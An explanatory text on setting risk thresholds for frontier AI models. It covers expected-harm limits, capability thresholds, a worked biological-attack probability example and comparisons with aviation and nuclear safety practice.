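Very different dangers can also have the same expected harm. A thousand frauds that cost $1 million each and a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster both have an expected cost of $1 billion, but a society may be far more willing to accept the frauds. Murray and colleagues' method probably underestimates risk when rare disasters account for much of the harm, because their experts give a range for the average outcome and not for the worst ones. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately.

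### Using risk estimates to set the tiers

Companies can combine the two approaches. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that a company first define how much risk is too much, then use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and base its decisions about a model mainly on those thresholds. They consider risk limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply reliably. They think risk estimates should influence decisions more directly if the estimates improve.

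Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may add at most one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a severe biological attack. If 20 groups a year attempt one, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most about one in 20,000. A trial to measure an effect that small would be impractically large. Even if every participant failed, a company would need about 60,000 of them to be 95% sure that the success rate was below one in 20,000. Experts would therefore have to judge which scores on ordinary tests correspond to that much help, and the company would set its capability threshold somewhat below those scores to be safe.

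The link between the limit and the test score would still be a matter of opinion. But critics could say whether they objected to the limit of one in 1,000, the assumption of 20 groups or the choice of score. With a threshold like "meaningful counterfactual assistance", these objections are hard to tell apart, because they all become disputes about what "meaningful" means.

Anterola and colleagues present their cyber calculation as this middle step, but they don't use it to set their threshold. They would require stronger safeguards once a model completes a simulated attack on a corporate network, and they say this rule would stand even if the dollar figures changed. A rule derived from their $1 billion limit would be much stricter, because by their estimate a model that never completes the attack already adds $49.9 billion. Either the limit is too low to be useful or the threshold is too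 high, and following Koessler and colleagues properly would mean deciding which.

Someone also has to set the limit, and Koessler and colleagues consider it most legitimate for regulators to do so. That seems right, because the people who would suffer from a biological attack or a long power cut have no say in a company's internal decisions.

### What aviation and nuclear safety can offer

Aviation regulators have for decades paired categories of failure with numerical limits on how often they may occur. Under a 1988 US Federal Aviation Administration standard, cited by Murray and colleagues, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The category and the limit apply to every manufacturer. Definitions of AI tiers usually describe a category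 without setting a numerical limit.

Like AI companies, nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of disasters that had hardly ever happened. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke a possible catastrophe down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the probabilities. The nuclear industry also relies on structured expert judgement where data is scarce, so an AI risk estimate isn't unscientific just because it uses experts.

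Jackson and colleagues explain the limits of this comparison in their workshop paper. The nuclear method works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail. A general-purpose AI model can do too many things in too many settings for anyone to make such a list. Unlike mechanical failures, attackers also adapt and can choose the moment that would do the most damage. A reactor stays much the same for decades, but an AI company may replace its best model within months, before analysts have finished estimating its risk.

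AI researchers can still borrow the practice of testing the parts when they can't test the whole. A trial can measure how much a model helps novices with a single laboratory technique, though not how often they would succeed in a biological attack. Researchers can compare the result with what the experts assumed for that step. They could do the same for the steps of a cyberattack.

Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before such trials take place. One of their risk models already makes a prediction that outsiders could check without a trial. Once AI models score nearly perfectly on BountyBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, each criminal group of a particular skill level should carry out many more attacks that both steal a victim's data and lock the victim out of it. Security companies that track ransomware should be able to detect an increase that large.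 The increase would be hard to attribute to AI alone, because attackers' tools and AI models are changing at the same time. But if no increase appeared, the team would know which of its estimates to revise.
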